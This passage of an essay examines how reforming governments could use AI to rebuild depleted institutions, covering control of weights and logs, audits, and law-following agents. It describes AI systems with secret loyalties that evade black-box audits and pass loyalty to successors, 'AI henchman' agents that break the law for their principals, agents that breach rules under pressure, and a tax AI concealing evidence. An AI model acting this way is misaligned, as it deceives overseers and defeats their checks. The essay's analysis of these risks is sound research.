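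States that never had enough trained people might gain the most from AI. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) examined almost 40,000 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians with an AI tool that flagged possible mistakes made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. OpenAI took part in the study, so independent confirmation would be useful. A similar tool might have helped Cambodian judges who had three months' training and no law books a great deal, but it would not have stopped the minister of justice from interfering by telephone.

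### Who controls the inherited systems

All of this assumes that the new government can log in to the AI systems. In July 2008, Terry Childs, a network engineer for the city of San Francisco, refused to give his superiors the passwords to the city's main computer network. The network kept running, but the city could not administer it for 12 days, until the mayor visited Childs in jail and he gave him the passwords.

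An AI system has more points of control than a network does. Training produces its *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and a government without a copy of them can use the system only on the owner's terms. The company that hosts the system can switch it off. The contract may settle who can read the logs, who can change the instructions and how much it costs to leave.

Courts depend on suppliers too. In May 2025, the Associated Press reported that the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court itself. Later that year, the court decided to move to open-source office software.

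Schneier and Sanders warn that AI companies can change their systems in ways that outsiders can't see. These companies are vulnerable to pressure from political leaders and have reasons to seek their favour. A firm that owes its contracts to the old government may therefore be slow to help a new government investigate its predecessor. Schneier and Sanders point to publicly developed AI as an alternative, citing Singapore's models.

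A government can replace a general-purpose model fairly easily, because several companies sell them and others publish weights that anyone can run. But it can't buy a replacement for twenty years of tax records, or for the record of who told the system to skip a construction firm.

### Hidden loyalties and unlawful work

Even full access may not be enough. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in their report on AI-enabled coups that someone could build a system that appears to serve an institution while secretly serving one person. If such a system helped develop its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that auditors who could only question small test models rarely detected such a loyalty, although monitoring the training data worked better. There is no public evidence that any government's system has a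 secret loyalty.

Random checks would be a poor way to find hidden favoritism. Suppose a tax system treats a million firms fairly except for 20 that it protects. If auditors re-examine 2,000 firms at random, they have about a 4% chance of picking at least one of the 20. They would be much more likely to find one if they started with firms owned by the old government's friends. Identifying those firms takes local knowledge more than computing power.

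Ordinary unlawful decisions are probably more common than secret loyalty, and some are easy to spot. If a court orders a ministry to recalculate 30,000 pensions under a known formula, anyone with a calculator can check a sample. It is harder to judge whether an investigator pressed a witness too hard, or whether a strange invoice has an innocent explanation. People who have never done such work may accept a well-written report because they don't know what it should contain.

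*Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026), which proposes a new test for AI agents, describes a similar weakness in existing tests. Testers who look only at an agent's final output can't see the steps it skipped, such as verifying that a person gave consent. A fraud report might likewise contain accurate bank records that the system had no legal right to obtain, so an experienced detective would probably ask to see the warrant before reading the rest.

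O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, expect that people without help will be unable to evaluate very capable systems reliably, and that trusted AI may have to monitor untrusted AI. A government could have a second company's system decide the same cases. If each system got 2% of cases wrong and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on only 4 cases in 10,000. But systems that learned from similar data may share mistakes, and someone has to establish that the monitoring system deserves trust. Checking would still require people who know the work, but a few dozen could examine the disagreements and plant known errors to test both systems, far fewer than it would take to do all the work by hand.

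### Whether agents stay within the rules

A government also needs agents that follow rules when breaking them would be convenient. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve language models as chatbots for company purchasing. Putting the rule in the instructions was not enough to make a model comply. Demands from managers, financial incentives and pressure from employees all caused large failures to comply. Stating the penalty for a violation could backfire, because it turned a legal duty into a cost-benefit calculation. Government agencies should expect similar failures, since a minister's demand for quick results is a lot like a manager's.

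In *ScrapeBench* (2026), agents with neutral instructions complied with websites' bans on automated copying less than 5% of the time. These rules are fairly minor, and an agent that ignores them might still respect a constitution. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which tests whether agents break EU law when handling ordinary requests, also found that agents trained with current methods fall short of the legal reliability needed to trust them. It did not cover multi-step tasks, which make up most of an investigation.

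The law limits whose records the state may search in a tax investigation, and an AI agent that searched the wrong company's accounts could ruin a case. A government that had dismissed its experienced staff might be less able to notice such a breach.

### AI agents that refuse unlawful orders

O'Keefe and colleagues want governments to use AI agents designed to obey the law. They contrast this kind of agent, a *law-following AI*, with an *AI henchman*, which breaks the law for the person it serves whenever the benefit seems worth the risk. A law-following AI is also loyal, but only within the law, so it would refuse an order to fabricate evidence.

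One example from O'Keefe and colleagues is a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny a disrespectful prisoner medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's sight. In the United States, the prisoner could sue a human warden. If an AI warden did the same, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the relevant statute covers only persons and the state may be immune. An AI warden also has no fear of prison or of losing its job. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want to prevent the act instead of relying on compensation afterwards.

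Under the proposal, an agent would have to reach a minimum score on a test of lawful behaviour before it could take a sensitive government job. Courts could set aside regulatory orders issued by a henchman. Government agents could refuse to deal with agents that lacked proof of lawful behaviour, and specially designed chips could block such agents from running. Nobody would have to translate every statute into code, since language models can already read laws and reason about them with some reliability. The proposal gives priority to constitutional and criminal law and does not demand perfect obedience to every law.

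Somebody still has to decide what the law means. An AI agent that relied on its own reading might reach a conclusion no lawyer shares and act on it thousands of times. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict what a court would decide, since that leaves authority with human judges. But many rules that bind a government are never litigated. The agent would also have to ignore the chance of a bribed judge or a presidential pardon, because neither makes an act lawful. Poland poses a further problem, because the status of about 3,000 judges there is in dispute.

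American presidents can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether the law could require an AI agent to reject one. They also worry that a single judge could change the behaviour of every law-following agent at once. They suggest giving such disputes to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

More than forty scholars discussed the proposal in Cambridge in August 2025. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that they asked whether an agent should follow a statute's wording or its purpose, which can lead to different decisions. Some feared that giving agents legal duties would draw attention away from the companies that build them. Few disputed that the threat of lawsuits would restrain government AI less than it restrains officials. Legal skill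 may be the smaller obstacle. An OpenAI model earned several A+ grades on law school exams in 2025, while an earlier one earned no better than a B in 2022. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) identifies a model in Spanish law for giving agents duties without full legal personality.

Law-following agents could refuse unlawful orders, as some of the officials a state has lost would have done, and could restore this check much faster than recruitment could. They would be less useful against a ruler who can change the law, because they would follow the new law. A refusal can also stay secret. In Hungary, officials disobeyed orders to shred documents and then leaked copies, but an agent that refuses to delete a file alerts nobody unless it has to report the order to someone outside the ministry. A ruler who appoints the people who test the agents can also lower the standard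 for passing. Because the agents depend on independent courts and testers, they could strengthen a human check but could hardly replace one.

### Two governments with 40 auditors each

Suppose two countries have each gone from 1,000 experienced tax auditors to 40, and each elects a reforming government for a four-year term. At the training and departure rates in the earlier rebuilding model, both need 16 years to get back to 1,000.

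AI could shorten this in two ways. If software did most of the work on each file, 100 auditors might be enough to direct and check it. If AI tutoring let each auditor train twice as many novices, the staff would grow by 45% a year instead of 20%.

| | Years to reach 1,000 auditors | Years to reach 100 auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI tutoring | 16 | 4.6 |
| With AI tutoring | 7.2 | 2.0 |

Neither change alone allows the rebuild to finish within a four-year term, but together they cut it to two years. These numbers are invented and generous, since no study has shown that AI tutoring doubles the supply of competent auditors.

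One of the two governments owns its tax system. It has a copy of the weights, runs the system on its own computers and keeps the logs. In the first month, its engineers find the instruction that protected certain firms, and the minister deletes it. The 40 auditors examine those firms themselves, with help from another company's AI, while novices practise on old files. After two years the office has 100 auditors and still has two years to bring cases.

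In the other country, a contractor close to the former prime minister holds the weights, the logs and the tax records, and its contract has five years left. The minister orders an audit, and the system reports no wrongdoing by the construction firm, but her auditors can't see what evidence the system left out. She buys a different AI model within weeks, but it has no records to search, and her novices have no files to practise on. If a court takes two and a half years to make the contractor hand everything over, the two-year rebuild will finish six months after her term ends. Her government's loss of capacity is practically irreversible, even though it started with as many auditors as the other government and could buy equally good AI.

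She might get the records sooner if parliament passed a law to seize them. A government with a majority like Magyar's could probably pass one in weeks, while one in Tusk's position might face a veto. So AI makes the outcome depend less on how many officials remain and more on legal power over systems and records.

Control of the system would not be enough if the 40 auditors were gone too. The government could still change the system's instructions, and AI could teach tax law to beginners. But when the system found no violations at a firm, nobody in the country would have the experience to judge whether it was right. The government would have to borrow auditors from abroad or trust a second AI system.

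Reformers who want the audit office to check their own government as well will have to give it a separate AI system, auditors whom the minister can't dismiss, and access to the logs.
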